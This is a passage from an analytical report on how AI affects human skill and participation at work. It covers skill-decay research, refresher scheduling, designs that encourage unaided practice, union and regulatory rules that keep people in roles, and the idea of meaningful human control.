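| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 |
| Interest rates, degrees and working from home together | 8.0 |

Remote work therefore accounts for at most a small part of the gap, and education for much more. With all three factors included, the true figure could be anywhere from a 19-point shortfall to a 3-point advantage for exposed jobs.

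Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that this result is hard to interpret. Demand for young graduates may have weakened for reasons unrelated to AI. But AI may also be best at the knowledge people learn at university, so adjusting for education would remove part of AI's effect. They found a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree, which counts somewhat against the first explanation.

Exposed and less exposed occupations had already diverged at times before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic, and the gap is smaller in national surveys than in the ADP data. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore present their findings as early descriptive evidence, not as an estimate of what AI caused.

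Studies with other data disagree:

- *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) also finds fewer young people entering exposed occupations, without a rise in unemployment among them.
- *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a British study in which firms highly exposed to AI slowed their hiring, particularly of juniors. It also cites national studies from Denmark and the United States that found no link between AI and overall employment.
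- *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) cites a study by Johnston and Makridis in which younger workers gained jobs and pay after AI spread, though Brynjolfsson and colleagues think its data may be too coarse.
- According to *The Capability Transfer*, the European Central Bank and the OECD attribute most of the weakness in youth employment to a cooling economy and a mismatch of skills.

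The studies that found no effect on overall employment don't contradict the payroll data. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, so a large fall in their employment would barely change the total.

Even if AI did cause the gap, it would show a loss of participation but not necessarily never-skilling, since some of the young people may have learned similar skills in another job. Payroll data can also miss never-skilling, because people can be employed without getting practice, as the surgical trainees in Beane's study were.

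### Where the measures disagree

Of these sources, only Gerlich's assessments come close to measuring skill, and they were made only once. The scale in *Who's in Charge?* measures dependence, as far as one can judge it from a conversation. The company figures and payrolls measure participation. The IBM and Wolters Kluwer surveys measure what people believe and fear about skill.

Some findings seem to disagree because of these differences. Nearly half of IBM's employees thought AI was already eroding their skills, while severe cases were rare in the Claude conversations. Both can be true, because a person can lose a skill at work without relying on a chatbot to run their life.

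Software development is the clearest example. It had one of the lowest rates of concern in the conversation study, but in Shen and Tamkin's experiment, engineers who used AI learned less about a new programming library. Sharma and colleagues count help with technical tasks as harmless unless it distorts people's beliefs or overrides their values. They also count losing the ability to navigate by the stars as harmless once GPS is available. By their standard, a programmer who leaves all the coding to Claude could therefore be fully in charge while losing the ability to program.

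Company figures and payroll data also give different impressions of human participation. Claude went from leading almost none of Anthropic's research to leading a quarter of it in six months, while experienced workers in AI-exposed occupations across the ADP sample kept their jobs. Anthropic is an unusual company, but the two measures could diverge even within a single firm, because an engineer who has stopped writing code and now reviews Claude's still counts as one full-time engineer on the payroll.

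## Tests of ways to keep skills in use

An employer who wants staff to stay able to work without an automated system has to decide how often they should practise, which depends on how fast the skill fades. Psychologists were studying skill loss long before AI, mostly in people who had stopped doing a task.

### How fast skills fade

Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998), in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, combined results from 53 articles. They used standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's scores spread, to measure how far performance fell between the end of training and a later test. An average trainee whose performance falls by one standard deviation would score below 84% of freshly trained people.

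In their summary, Arthur and colleagues report that people lost an average of 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year without practice. A loss of that size would put the average person below about 92% of people fresh from training. Arthur and colleagues instead interpret it as performing at less than 92% of the earlier level, which misreads the statistic and makes the loss sound mild.

The estimate is also rough. Only three results covered gaps of more than a year. The average loss was larger for gaps of one to seven days (1.0 standard deviations) than for gaps of one to three months (0.65), probably because the studies used different tasks. Across all gaps, people lost 1.15 standard deviations on mental tasks and 0.75 on physical ones. This fits the simulator tests by Casner and colleagues, in which pilots flew by hand better than they navigated.

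A newer and much larger review, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), covers only skills with a physical component, such as resuscitation. It combines 1,344 results from 457 reports. After about six and a half months without using a skill, people had lost half of what they had gained in training when tests measured accuracy. When tests measured speed, the same loss took about 13 months.

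Skills vary widely around these averages. In *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, the doctoral thesis behind the review, Tatel (2023) found that the length of the gap explained only 14% of the variation in accuracy results. Accuracy faded more slowly when people had occasional chances to use the skill. People retained real-world tasks better than laboratory ones, and tended to retain complex physical tasks better than simple ones. By contrast, *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, which also covers knowledge, links heavier mental demands to greater loss. A curve for chest compressions therefore can't reliably predict how fast a doctor will forget how to diagnose.

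The benefit of thorough original training is less clear. Older reviews described overlearning as the most important protection against forgetting, but only 30 of the 178 results that Arthur and colleagues analysed included any information on it. Tatel found no clear effect of the number of training trials. The timing of practice seems to matter, at least in mathematics. *A Meta-analytic Review of the Effectiveness of Spacing and Retrieval Practice* (Murray, Horner and Göbel, 2025) found a small to medium advantage for spreading practice over several sessions.

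People also relearn a skill much faster than they first learned it, so a short refresher may be enough. But someone who needs the skill without warning may not get a second attempt. Tatel gives the example of resuscitation, where the quality of the first chest compressions can determine whether the patient lives.

### Calculating a refresher interval

Suppose a hospital uses machines to give chest compressions but wants its nurses to still be able to give them by hand. After training, the average nurse scores 1.5 standard deviations above the pass mark, so about 93% pass. The hospital wants at least 80% to be able to pass at any time.

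For 80% to pass, the average must stay 0.84 standard deviations above the pass mark, so the hospital can accept a loss of 0.66. Tatel's average line for accuracy puts the loss after $m$ months at

$$0.25 + 0.08\,m$$

This reaches 0.66 after about five months, so the hospital should schedule a refresher every five months.

The calculation assumes that scores follow a bell curve whose width stays the same, that nurses get no practice between refreshers, and that each refresher restores the level they reached in training. Its weakest assumption is that compression skill fades at the average rate for all the skills Tatel covered. If it faded half as fast, at 0.04 a month, the interval would be ten months. Nearly half the gaps Tatel analysed were shorter than a week, so the line is less reliable for long intervals.

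If the hospital wanted 90% of nurses to be able to pass, it could accept a loss of only 0.22. The line starts at a loss of 0.25, so no interval would be short enough, and the hospital would have to improve the original training. If it raised the average to two standard deviations above the pass mark, a refresher every 11 months would meet the 80% target, provided better-trained nurses lose skill at the same rate. The hospital could check these estimates by testing a few nurses without notice after three months, then adjust the schedule.

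### Scheduled practice in aviation and the navy

Aviation has the most experience with scheduled practice, but regulators leave much of the detail to airlines. In an alert, the FAA (2022) asks airlines to include manual flying in their operating policies, ground training, flight training and proficiency checks. The European Union's regulator, EASA, gives similar advice in *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025) and states that it is not mandatory.

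Crews usually have to choose when to practise manual flying. *Maintaining Manual Skills* (Werfelman, 2017) reports that the FAA wants them to decide by weighing the threats and possible errors on each flight. AVweb's *FAA Urges Maintenance Of Manual Flight Skills* reports that suitable times include periods of low workload, and that automation is preferable when workload is high or the flying must be precise.

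This is sensible with passengers on board, but it means pilots practise in conditions quite unlike a real emergency. The FAA also advises pilots not to practise in airspace with reduced vertical separation between aircraft, which includes most airliners' cruising heights. The pilots of Air France 447 had to fly by hand at 35,000 feet, and practice that followed this advice would not have prepared them. They could have learned to do this safely only in a simulator.

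Pilots also get little manual practice on ordinary flights. RASG-PA reports that manual flight averaged less than five minutes of total flight time in data from three large airlines. If that average is per flight, a pilot who handled the controls on 200 flights a year would get less than 17 hours of manual flying.

The evidence for the guidance is weaker than its wording suggests. A working group advising the FAA says the study by Casner and colleagues concluded that mental flying skills "erode quickly if not practiced", but the study tested each pilot on a single day, so it could not measure how quickly skills erode. The FAA also advises against fixed quotas, which leaves airlines with no agreed amount of practice to aim for.

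Simulators let pilots practise failures that would be too dangerous to stage in the air, and regular checks show who needs more training. The checks may also slow the loss of skill, since Tatel counted earlier tests among the occasional chances to use a skill. The main difficulty is realism. Arthur and colleagues found that performance fell by 0.94 standard deviations when the later test resembled the training and by 2.07 when it did not, though the second figure rests on only four results. The airline refresher training in Casner and colleagues' study also seems to have lacked realism, so a simulator session that follows a known script is a poor substitute for one that surprises the crew.

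The US Navy had mostly stopped teaching celestial navigation, which means working out a ship's position from the sun and stars. Its academy dropped the requirement to learn it in the late 1990s, but brought the subject back in 2015 because of concern that an enemy could disrupt GPS. Sharma and colleagues count the loss of this skill as harmless, but a navy has to plan for a war in which GPS isn't available.

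Teaching celestial navigation again is a small burden compared with losing a ship's position in wartime, and it maintains a group of people who can teach the method. But an officer who learned it once at the academy may not remember it years later, because it combines mental work with a fixed sequence of steps, and skill at such tasks seems to fade relatively fast. The Navy would need to test officers at sea, without GPS, to find out whether they can still do it.

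### Handing the task back for a while

Scheduled practice usually takes place apart from the automated work. In *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tested a way to build practice into that work. Volunteers in a simulated cockpit steered and managed fuel while an automated system monitored the engine readings. They also had to notice when that system failed.

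During the first 40 minutes with the automation, participants missed many failures. The researchers then turned it off for ten minutes so that one group had to watch the engines themselves, and then turned it back on. Another group had to do this only if they had been monitoring poorly. Both groups later caught more failures than people whose automation had stayed on throughout.

Ten minutes of manual work made people more watchful but added some workload. This is good evidence that manual work can reduce automation complacency. It is weak evidence about preserving skill, because 40 minutes is too short for people to forget how to watch a dial. In a real cockpit, it would also be risky for the system to hand back the task at a busy moment.

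### Deciding before seeing the machine's answer

Software can also require people to think before they get help. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, asked 199 people to choose which ingredient of a meal to replace to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI gave advice that was sometimes wrong. Some participants had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice, some had to wait for it, and others saw it only if they asked. These designs made people less likely to accept wrong advice than designs that just displayed a recommendation and an explanation.

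People can resist bad advice without learning to do the task themselves. In *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, Gajos and Mamykina (2022) tested this with similar decisions about food. When people made their own choice before seeing a recommendation with an explanation, their decisions improved but they did not learn. They did learn when the AI gave only an explanation and left them to work out the answer.

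This suggests that committing to an answer before seeing the right one is not enough to build a skill, perhaps because people who are then shown the right answer have little reason to study why it is right. Go players, who seem to have learned a great deal from programs, analyse the machine's moves at length after a game. But the food experiments lasted one session and involved beginners. An experienced radiologist who reads every scan before seeing the AI's opinion gets full practice, and might keep a skill this way even if a beginner would not acquire it.

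### Hints and feedback on one's own AI use

A tool can also give hints instead of the answer. Bastani and colleagues' tutor, which did this, prevented most or all of the harm that a plain chatbot did to Turkish students' exam results. Companies now offer similar tools, such as ChatGPT's Study Mode and Claude's Learning Mode. But weaker students may lose motivation when they can't get an answer, and students can often open an ordinary chatbot in another window.

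In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to help people without restricting them. In August 2026 they recruited 720 adults in Britain to practise ten fraction problems and then solve six more alone. They analysed the results of 704. Four groups had an AI assistant that gave guidance by default and the full answer if asked, and a fifth group had no AI.

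After each problem, two of the AI groups got feedback on how they had used the assistant, what this meant for their own practice and what to notice about their understanding next time. Two groups, one of which also got the feedback, earned points with no cash value. A correct answer earned ten points if they had used no AI or only guidance, but one point if they had asked for the full answer.

| Group | Problems on which people asked for the full answer | Score on the unaided test |
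|---|---|---|
| No AI | n/a | 65% |
| AI only | 18% | 62% |
| AI and feedback | 13% | 67% |
| AI and points | 15% | 58% |
| AI, feedback and points | 10% | 64% |

Feedback roughly halved the odds that a person would ask for the full answer to a given problem. About as many people asked at least once with feedback as without it, but those who got feedback were less likely to ask again. After asking for one answer, they asked for the next one 56% of the time, compared with 70% for people without feedback. The points made people use the assistant less overall, but did not clearly reduce requests for full answers or improve their scores.

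Feedback had a small and uncertain effect on unaided performance. People who got it scored about 5 or 6 percentage points higher than the other AI users, or about a third of a question out of six. The researchers tested only for an improvement, which they had predicted in advance (p = 0.03). The two-sided 95% interval for the odds of a correct answer runs from 2% lower to 133% higher, which narrowly includes the possibility of no effect.

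Feedback also brought people only to about the level of those who had practised without AI. The trial found no clear harm from AI, since the gap between 65% and 62% could easily be due to chance. Maier and colleagues suggest that having to ask for the full answer discouraged many people from getting it, and fewer than 40% of those with AI alone ever asked. If so, building a small inconvenience into the tool may have some of the same effect as feedback.

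People who asked for more answers did worse on the test, but the researchers had not tested anyone's ability beforehand, so less able people may have asked more often. Feedback did not make people noticeably better at predicting their own scores. It may have worked mainly as a reminder to try. If so, an office worker who sees the same message every day might soon ignore it. An employer would also have to record and classify its staff's requests, which some would consider surveillance.

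### Proposals for medicine

Doctors' training already limits what a beginner may do alone, so writers on medical AI have proposed similar limits on access to the tool. *Managing the Human Fallback* lists several that come from a 2026 paper by Keren and colleagues:

- **Settings without AI**, such as a regular clinic in which doctors work unaided.
- **A minimum number of cases** that a trainee must handle before getting access.
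- **Staged access**, which gives trainees more of the system's functions as they gain experience.
- **Judgement before AI**, in which doctors record their own opinion before they see the machine's.

Of these, only making a judgement before consulting AI resembles anything tested in the experiments above, and the participants in those experiments were not doctors. The others are recommendations. Caosun and Aral also recommend periods of unassisted work and gradually increasing autonomy, based on their economic model, as summarised in University of Duisburg-Essen's *The Augmentation Trap Model*.

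The colonoscopy studies provide some indirect evidence about working without AI. The Polish endoscopists whose unaided detection fell did almost half the later examinations without AI. If AI caused the fall, this much unaided work did not prevent it. Endoscopists at the Japanese hospital also worked both with and without AI, and their unaided detection did not decline. Neither group was deliberately practising, and nobody told them afterwards what they had missed. A clinic that wants AI-free sessions to preserve skill may have to add that feedback.

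Requiring trainees to handle a minimum number of cases before they get access to AI addresses never-skilling more directly, because they can't skip the practice. The right number is unknown. Researchers could randomly assign trainees to handle 20, 100 or 300 cases first, then test them all without AI a year later. Too high a minimum would delay trainees' experience with a system they will probably use for the rest of their careers.

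Tsim and colleagues prefer deciding task by task to setting the same limit for everyone. In their framework, trainees judge whether to hand a task to AI, do it with AI, or learn it from a human expert. They acknowledge a problem with this, citing a study in which at least 95% of 157 first-year medical students overestimated their own performance with simulated patients. Trainees this overconfident will probably hand over tasks without realising that they can't check the result, so a supervisor should make the judgement at first.

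### Less reliance, better learning and lasting skill

A person can rely less on a tool without learning more, as in the food experiments, or can learn more by the end of a session and forget it months later. Reports on these measures still often describe any success as protection against deskilling. The table lists what the studies have measured for each outcome, and a dash marks an outcome they did not measure.

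| Measure | Less reliance on the system | Better learning | Better unaided performance months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occasional practice | – | – | Slower loss of accuracy in physical skills |
| Handing back a task | More failures caught within the session | – | – |
| Deciding before seeing the AI's answer | Less acceptance of wrong advice | None found | – |
| Hints in place of answers | Fewer requests for answers | Better than a plain chatbot, no better than textbooks | – |
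| Feedback on AI use | Fewer requests for answers | Small gain in the same session | – |
| Minimum cases and staged access | – | – | – |

Occasional practice has the best evidence of a lasting effect and is the least tied to any particular technology. That evidence comes from comparing different studies, so something other than practice may explain part of the difference. Designers of AI tools have mostly tested outcomes they can measure within an hour. Maier and colleagues could have learned much more by inviting their participants back after three months, though some would not have returned.

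### Why people avoid these measures

A measure that works in an experiment may fail in the workplace because people avoid it. In the trial by Buçinca and colleagues, participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that did most to stop them from accepting wrong advice. A software company that relies on customer ratings would be tempted to remove those features. Casner and colleagues found that pilots often avoid practice too.

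Employees' reluctance to work without AI is often reasonable. An employee who drafts a report alone will take longer than a colleague who uses AI, and will get no credit for the skill this preserves. Telling people that practice is good for them does not change these incentives, but a manager could change them by setting aside paid time for unaided work and excluding it from productivity figures.

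Measures that depend on willpower may also miss the people who need them most. Buçinca and colleagues found that their designs gave more help to people who enjoy demanding thought than to people who don't. In the feedback trial, people who disliked such thinking or lacked confidence asked for the most answers, although the researchers found no sign that feedback helped them less. Optional practice sessions will probably attract staff who already keep their skills up.

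How to reduce avoidance depends on why people need the skill. Locking one chatbot achieves little because a student can always find another, and a supervised exam gives a better reason to practise. A hospital controls its own equipment and can switch off the AI for particular cases. If it chose a few cases at random each week, doctors would find the practice harder to evade than if they chose the cases themselves, and the results would also show whether their unaided performance was falling.

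### Practising at a patient's expense

Switching off a useful AI can harm the patient being examined. In the American veterans' hospitals, AI raised adenoma detection by about five percentage points compared with hospitals still waiting for it. At that rate, if a clinic switches off the AI for 100 of the 1,000 colonoscopies it performs each year, about five more patients will leave with undetected adenomas.

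Suppose also that this practice prevents a six-point fall in unaided detection, the size of the fall in Poland. If the AI is out of order for 20 examinations a year, the practice saves about one patient from a missed adenoma, but it harms five. The AI would have to be out of order for about 80 examinations a year before the practice protected as many patients as it harmed.

The answer could change if practising without AI also helps doctors search better when the AI is on. Raising detection by just over half a percentage point in the other 900 examinations would make up for the five missed patients. Nobody has measured whether practice has this effect. A clinic that claims AI-free sessions benefit patients is assuming that it does, unless the clinic's AI fails unusually often.

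Doctors can often practise without withholding the AI's help from patients. A radiologist can record an opinion on a scan before looking at the AI's, which takes slightly longer but still gives the patient the benefit of both. An endoscopist could similarly search each part of the bowel twice, first without the AI and then with it, but this would prolong an uncomfortable examination. Endoscopists can also practise on recordings of earlier colonoscopies. This puts no patient at risk, and the trainer can tell them straight away what they missed, although finding a growth in a recording may not be quite the same skill as finding one while steering the camera.

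If a hospital still needs doctors to practice on real patients, it should tell those patients that a more accurate procedure exists and let them refuse. Some would accept for the sake of future patients, as people do when they let a trainee operate. But if well-informed patients mostly refused, the practice would fall on people who did not understand the choice or felt unable to object. A hospital could limit the harm by having doctors practice unaided on cases that a second doctor will check.

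## Rules and agreements that keep people in the work

A hospital can decide how much its doctors practise without AI. In other fields, governments, unions and sports bodies have set field-wide rules that require people to do some of the work, even if a machine could do it. The reasons for these rules differ, and they largely determine whether a rule will last as machines improve.

### Two pilots in the cockpit

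European Union law requires two pilots on commercial flights in any jet, and in any other aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. Manufacturers want to relax this rule during the cruise, so that one pilot can fly while the other sleeps. According to AVweb's *Proposal Launched For Single-Pilot Airline Ops During Cruise Flight Phase*, Airbus and Dassault argued that this would ease pilot shortages and give crews more rest on long flights. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, was considering allowing it as early as 2027.

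EASA commissioned a study of whether such flights could be as safe as flights with two pilots at the controls. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, concluded that nobody can currently demonstrate this. A lone pilot has no one to check their decisions. In one simulated flight, a pilot made a mistake in choosing a diversion airport, and the crew corrected it only after the other pilot returned. Illness is also harder to detect. In a simulation study, colleagues took an average of 90 seconds to notice that a pilot was incapacitated, and the available sensors are slower and less accurate. The resting pilot may be groggy for up to 35 minutes after waking. Healthy pilots also need a toilet break about every two hours, but the solo shifts in the study lasted up to two and a half.

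The study leaves open whether it is dangerous for one pilot to fly alone during cruise. Manufacturers had not given the researchers details of some of the systems meant to support a lone pilot. In one simulator experiment, grogginess had no measurable effect on how crews performed, though few pilots took part.

The two-pilot rule seems to cost airlines little at present. The proposal is meant to reduce the number of pilots on long flights, but Rutten and colleagues expected no savings unless regulators also let crews work longer hours.

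EASA has put the idea on hold, as AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single-Pilot Operations Research* (2025) reports. It will reconsider only when manufacturers have developed and tested "smart cockpit" systems, according to AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops*. In its *RCO Update* (2025), ALPA, the American pilots' union, credits its own campaigning for the delay. The rule therefore stands, but European governments had earlier asked ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, to prepare for smaller crews, so they evidently don't regard a second pilot as valuable in itself.

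### Dockworkers and their cranes

Dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts struck for three days in October 2024 while their union, the International Longshoremen's Association, was negotiating a new contract. Nearly 99% of voting members approved the contract, according to *East and Gulf Coast Ports Avoid Chaos as Dockworkers Seal Landmark* (Schuler, 2025).

Under USMX's *Master Contract*, which the union signed with an alliance of shipping lines and port employers, no employer may build a fully automated terminal or use fully automated equipment to handle containers before 30 September 2030. "Fully automated" means "devoid of human interaction", so a terminal with one person pressing a button might escape the ban. More specific rules cover the cranes:

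- Employers may not use remotely operated cranes to load and unload ships.
- They may operate new yard cranes remotely, but each crane needs at least one operator whenever it serves ships and trucks at the same time.
- That operator must control the movement of the cargo, with technology only assisting.

An employer who wants to introduce other technology has to negotiate staffing with the union. If they can't agree within 120 days, a joint committee has 30 days to settle the matter, and after that an arbitrator makes a binding decision. The union can therefore delay semi-automation but can't veto it. This was a compromise, since the union had earlier said it would accept no semi-automation, according to The Maritime Executive's *ILA Members Ratify 6-Year Contract with Accommodations for Technology*.

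The stated purpose is to protect the workforce while improving safety and productivity. If one remote operator could manage a terminal's three yard cranes, each running 4,000 hours a year, keeping one operator for each crane would cost an extra $432,000 a year at the top basic wage of $54 an hour, before overtime and benefits.

West Coast dockworkers made a different choice. Their contract forbids the union to interfere with labour-saving devices, according to the *Technology Automation Fact Sheet* (2025) from PMA, the port employers' association there. Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump* describes a terminal in Long Beach, California, where autonomous trucks and cranes have entirely replaced human operators.

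### Screenwriters and actors

The Writers Guild of America (WGA), the union of American screenwriters, won its first rules on AI in 2023, after a strike that lasted 148 days according to IPWatchdog's *Cold Open* (2023). According to the WGA's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a studio that gives a writer an AI-generated screenplay must treat that person as the first writer and can't pay only the rewrite fee. The studio must also disclose any AI material it gives a writer, and it can't require a writer to use AI. Studios can still generate scripts, but the rules remove much of the saving from doing so.

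According to WGA (2026), 90% of voting members approved a new agreement that preserves these protections until May 2030. Studios must now also notify the union if they license scripts to train commercial AI systems.

According to their union, SAG-AFTRA, American actors struck for 118 days in 2023 for a contract that included their first AI protections. Their 2026 agreement runs until June 2030 and has stricter rules on "Synthetics". The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) defines a Synthetic as an AI-generated figure that looks like a real performer but resembles no identifiable person, has no human voice actor, and fills a role for which the studio has hired nobody.

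Studios have agreed that they don't intend to put a Synthetic in a role a human would otherwise play unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film. Before doing so, they must notify the union and bargain with it. If a studio breaks these commitments, the union can seek damages greater than the wage an actor would have earned. The agreement mentions both the effect on employment and the central role of human performance in film, so it is meant to protect human acting as well as actors' income.

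The rule's protection will depend on arbitrators because the two sides did not define "significant additional value", according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*. If arbitrators count a lower budget as value, the rule may achieve very little.

### Chess and Go without engines

A chess program on an ordinary phone can beat the world champion. The International Chess Federation's *Laws of Chess* forbid players to use notes, advice or any other outside source of information during a game, or to have an electronic device in the playing venue without the arbiter's approval. Professional Go has similar restrictions. If both players relayed a program's moves, the game would be a contest between programs.

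Enforcing the ban on outside help means searches and constant suspicion, and honest players sometimes face accusations they can't disprove. Some players do cheat. In 2019 the chess federation banned the grandmaster Igors Rausis for six years and took away his title after he used a phone in a toilet during a tournament. In 2020 the Korean Go association suspended a 13-year-old professional for a year for using a program in an online game. The ban remains in force, and players may still study with programs between games, as the Go professionals who improved after 2016 did.

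### The Amish

The Amish, a Christian community in North America, decide as a group which technologies to use. The sociologist Donald Kraybill describes the process in *The Riddle of Amish Culture* (revised 2001), a study of the Amish in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania. Each congregation of a few dozen families has its own mostly unwritten rules, called the Ordnung. When someone starts using a new device, the ministers may tolerate it or discuss it with ministers from other congregations. Twice a year, before communion, the baptised members meet to affirm the rules, and a congregation that can't agree may postpone communion.

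When the Amish decide whether to allow a device, they mainly consider how it would affect the community. Members may ride in a hired car but may not own one, because car owners could easily live and work far from their neighbours. Lancaster farmers may use a tractor to power machines at the barn, but they work their fields with horses, which keeps farms small and gives the whole family something to do. Families keep their telephones outside the house, often in a booth that several of them share.

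The Amish travel slowly, do hard physical work and normally leave school after eighth grade, which narrows their options if they want to live elsewhere. They accept the church's rules as adults, at baptism. Anyone who persistently breaks them afterwards may be shunned, and even relatives may refuse to eat at the same table. Even so, most Amish children join the church, and the population has passed 400,000 and doubles about every 20 years.

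### What each rule protects

| Rule | Safety | Income | Skill | The activity itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two pilots | Main reason | Side benefit for pilots | Little | – |
| Dockworkers' contract | Secondary aim | Main reason | Some, if operators really control the cranes | – |
| Writers' agreement | – | Main reason | Little | Partly |
| Actors' agreement | – | A stated reason | Varies | A stated reason |
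| Chess and Go | – | Side benefit for professionals | Strongly | Main reason |
| Amish rules | – | – | Farm and craft skills | Main reason: shared work and community |

Several of these rules keep people in their roles without maintaining their skills. The two-pilot rule doesn't require either pilot to fly by hand, and on ordinary flights they do so only briefly. The two pilots at the controls of Asiana 214 still reacted too late to the falling airspeed.

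If the studio consents, a screenwriter can draft with AI and still earn a writer's fee, but they get less practice at writing. The actors' agreement goes further. An actor could be paid for a performance they never gave, because a digital replica of a real actor may count as human performance when a studio has to justify using a Synthetic.

To preserve skill, a rule has to specify what the person does. Chess rules, for example, require players to find every move themselves. The writers' 2026 agreement has a similar rule outside its AI section. According to WGA, some streaming and pay-television series will have to employ two writers during production, in addition to the head writer. This provides jobs and also gives less experienced writers a chance to learn how a script becomes a programme.

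The reason for a rule also determines when it should end. If engineers showed that a jet with one pilot was at least as safe as a jet with two, safety would no longer justify requiring the second pilot. Airliners, for example, used to carry a flight engineer as a third crew member. In 1981 a US presidential task force concluded that two pilots could safely fly new models such as the Boeing 757 and 767, and flight engineers then gradually disappeared from airline cockpits.

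Rules that protect income can end when someone offers workers enough money. Since 1960, American dockworkers have received a royalty on container cargo that they no longer pack or unpack by hand. The royalty, now part of the Master Contract, supports their incomes but does not restore that work.

Better machines don't weaken the case for human chess in the way they can for human flying, partly because chess puts nobody outside the game at serious risk. Programs have been stronger than the best players for about two decades, which has made the ban on outside help more necessary.

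### Higher costs and protected insiders

Many economists object to rules that require people to do work a machine could do more cheaply, because customers pay higher prices and workers stay in jobs where they produce less than they could elsewhere. Such rules also slow later improvements, because companies learn to use new equipment by operating it. The rules benefit people who already have the jobs. Under the dockworkers' contract, new employees start at $30 an hour while experienced workers earn $54. People who might have found work through cheaper trade have no vote on the terms.

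A rule can survive even if it costs more than it is worth, because the cost is spread thinly and can be hard to see. If the three cranes in the earlier example move 240,000 containers a year, the extra operators add $1.80 to the cost of moving each one. That is a fraction of a cent on a pair of shoes, too little for shoppers to campaign over, but the operators will fight hard to keep their jobs.

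An appendix to the Master Contract claims that skilled operators using cameras and sensors can match the precision of automated cranes. If they could also match the cost, employers would have little reason to replace them and the union would hardly need the rule. The claim makes keeping operators look less expensive, but it doesn't eliminate the extra cost.

Defenders of these rules can reply that lower prices don't compensate a crane operator who loses a career, unless someone shares the gains with them. A six-year contract gives people time to retrain or retire. A shared rule can also protect skill and bargaining power where competition would otherwise erode them. These are good arguments for slowing automation or making employers pay for it, but weaker ones for banning it indefinitely.

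The objection is weak when applied to chess or the Amish. Replacing the players would not make a chess tournament more efficient, since the point is to watch people play. The Amish themselves live with most of the drawbacks of their choices, although their children live with some of them before they are old enough to agree.

### What makes such rules last

Rules are easiest to enforce when violations are visible. An inspector can count the pilots in a cockpit or check whether a crane has an operator. The dockworkers' union can demand an independent audit. A terminal that breaks the technology rules must pay $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, which is more than eight times what the terminal in the example would save. A terminal that replaced more than 16 such operators would save more than it paid, but if it refused to acknowledge the violation, the union could also withhold labour.

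Rules on AI writing are much harder to enforce, because a studio that rewrites a generated draft before handing it over may leave no evidence that AI was used. Chess organisers have a similar problem, since they can search players at a tournament but not those playing online from home. So do the Amish, whose neighbours will notice a car but not a smartphone in someone's pocket.

Rules also last longer when competitors have to follow them. The Master Contract binds rival shipping lines and terminal operators from Maine to Texas, so none of them can undercut the others by automating fully. But cargo can go elsewhere. The union and employers cut the royalties and related charges from $5.10 to 55 cents a ton for goods travelling to or from the Caribbean region through certain ports, because the full rate made it hard for carriers to compete.

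The Amish have made similar concessions. When milk buyers began requiring refrigerated tanks, church leaders in Lancaster County allowed them if farmers powered them with diesel engines instead of mains electricity. Airlines compete across borders, which may explain why pilots' unions are taking their case to ICAO as well as to national regulators.

Enforcement can matter much less when customers want the human version. Chess has an audience for human games, and an organiser who secretly used programs would destroy the product. A shipper doesn't care who lifted a container as long as it arrives on time. Film is harder to predict. Viewers may prefer human actors and writers, but they can act on this preference only if they know how a film was made. The writers' agreement requires studios to tell the writer, but not the audience, about AI material.

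All three American labour agreements expire between May and September 2030. If audiences have accepted synthetic actors by then, or automated ports elsewhere have become much cheaper, the unions will have to defend the same rules with less bargaining power.

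## Skill and meaningful human control

Labour contracts and the laws of chess reserve work for people by stating who must do it. Rules on weapons and high-risk AI usually let a machine do the work if a person stays in control, but they rarely specify how skilled at the work that person must be.

### A campaign phrase and its two conditions

Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate on autonomous weapons in 2013. The British government had promised that its weapons would always be under human control, and Article 36 objected that this could mean almost anything. A soldier who presses a button whenever a light comes on has some control over a weapon, but not the kind the campaigners wanted.

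Article 36's *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024) supports treating a weapon as autonomous even if it needs "nominal human input" after someone activates it. Otherwise, a state could avoid the rules by adding a button for someone to press.

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to give the phrase a precise meaning in "Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems" (2018). They started from a theory of moral responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, on which people control what they do if the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. For a system made up of people and machines, this becomes two conditions:

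1. Tracking: the system must respond to the human reasons that matter in the situation, and to the facts that bear on them.
2. Tracing: at least one person who designed or uses the system must be able to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others can rightly hold them responsible for those effects.

An accident from the invasion of Iraq illustrates both. In March 2003 an American Patriot air-defence battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing its two crew members. The Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. According to the British Ministry of Defence's inquiry, the soldiers had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

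The battery did badly on tracking, because everyone involved had an overwhelming reason not to shoot at an ally and this reason had too little influence on what the battery did. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those that Iraq might have, and a Tornado descending towards its base met them. The battery also lacked communications equipment that would have given the soldiers a wider picture of the air traffic.

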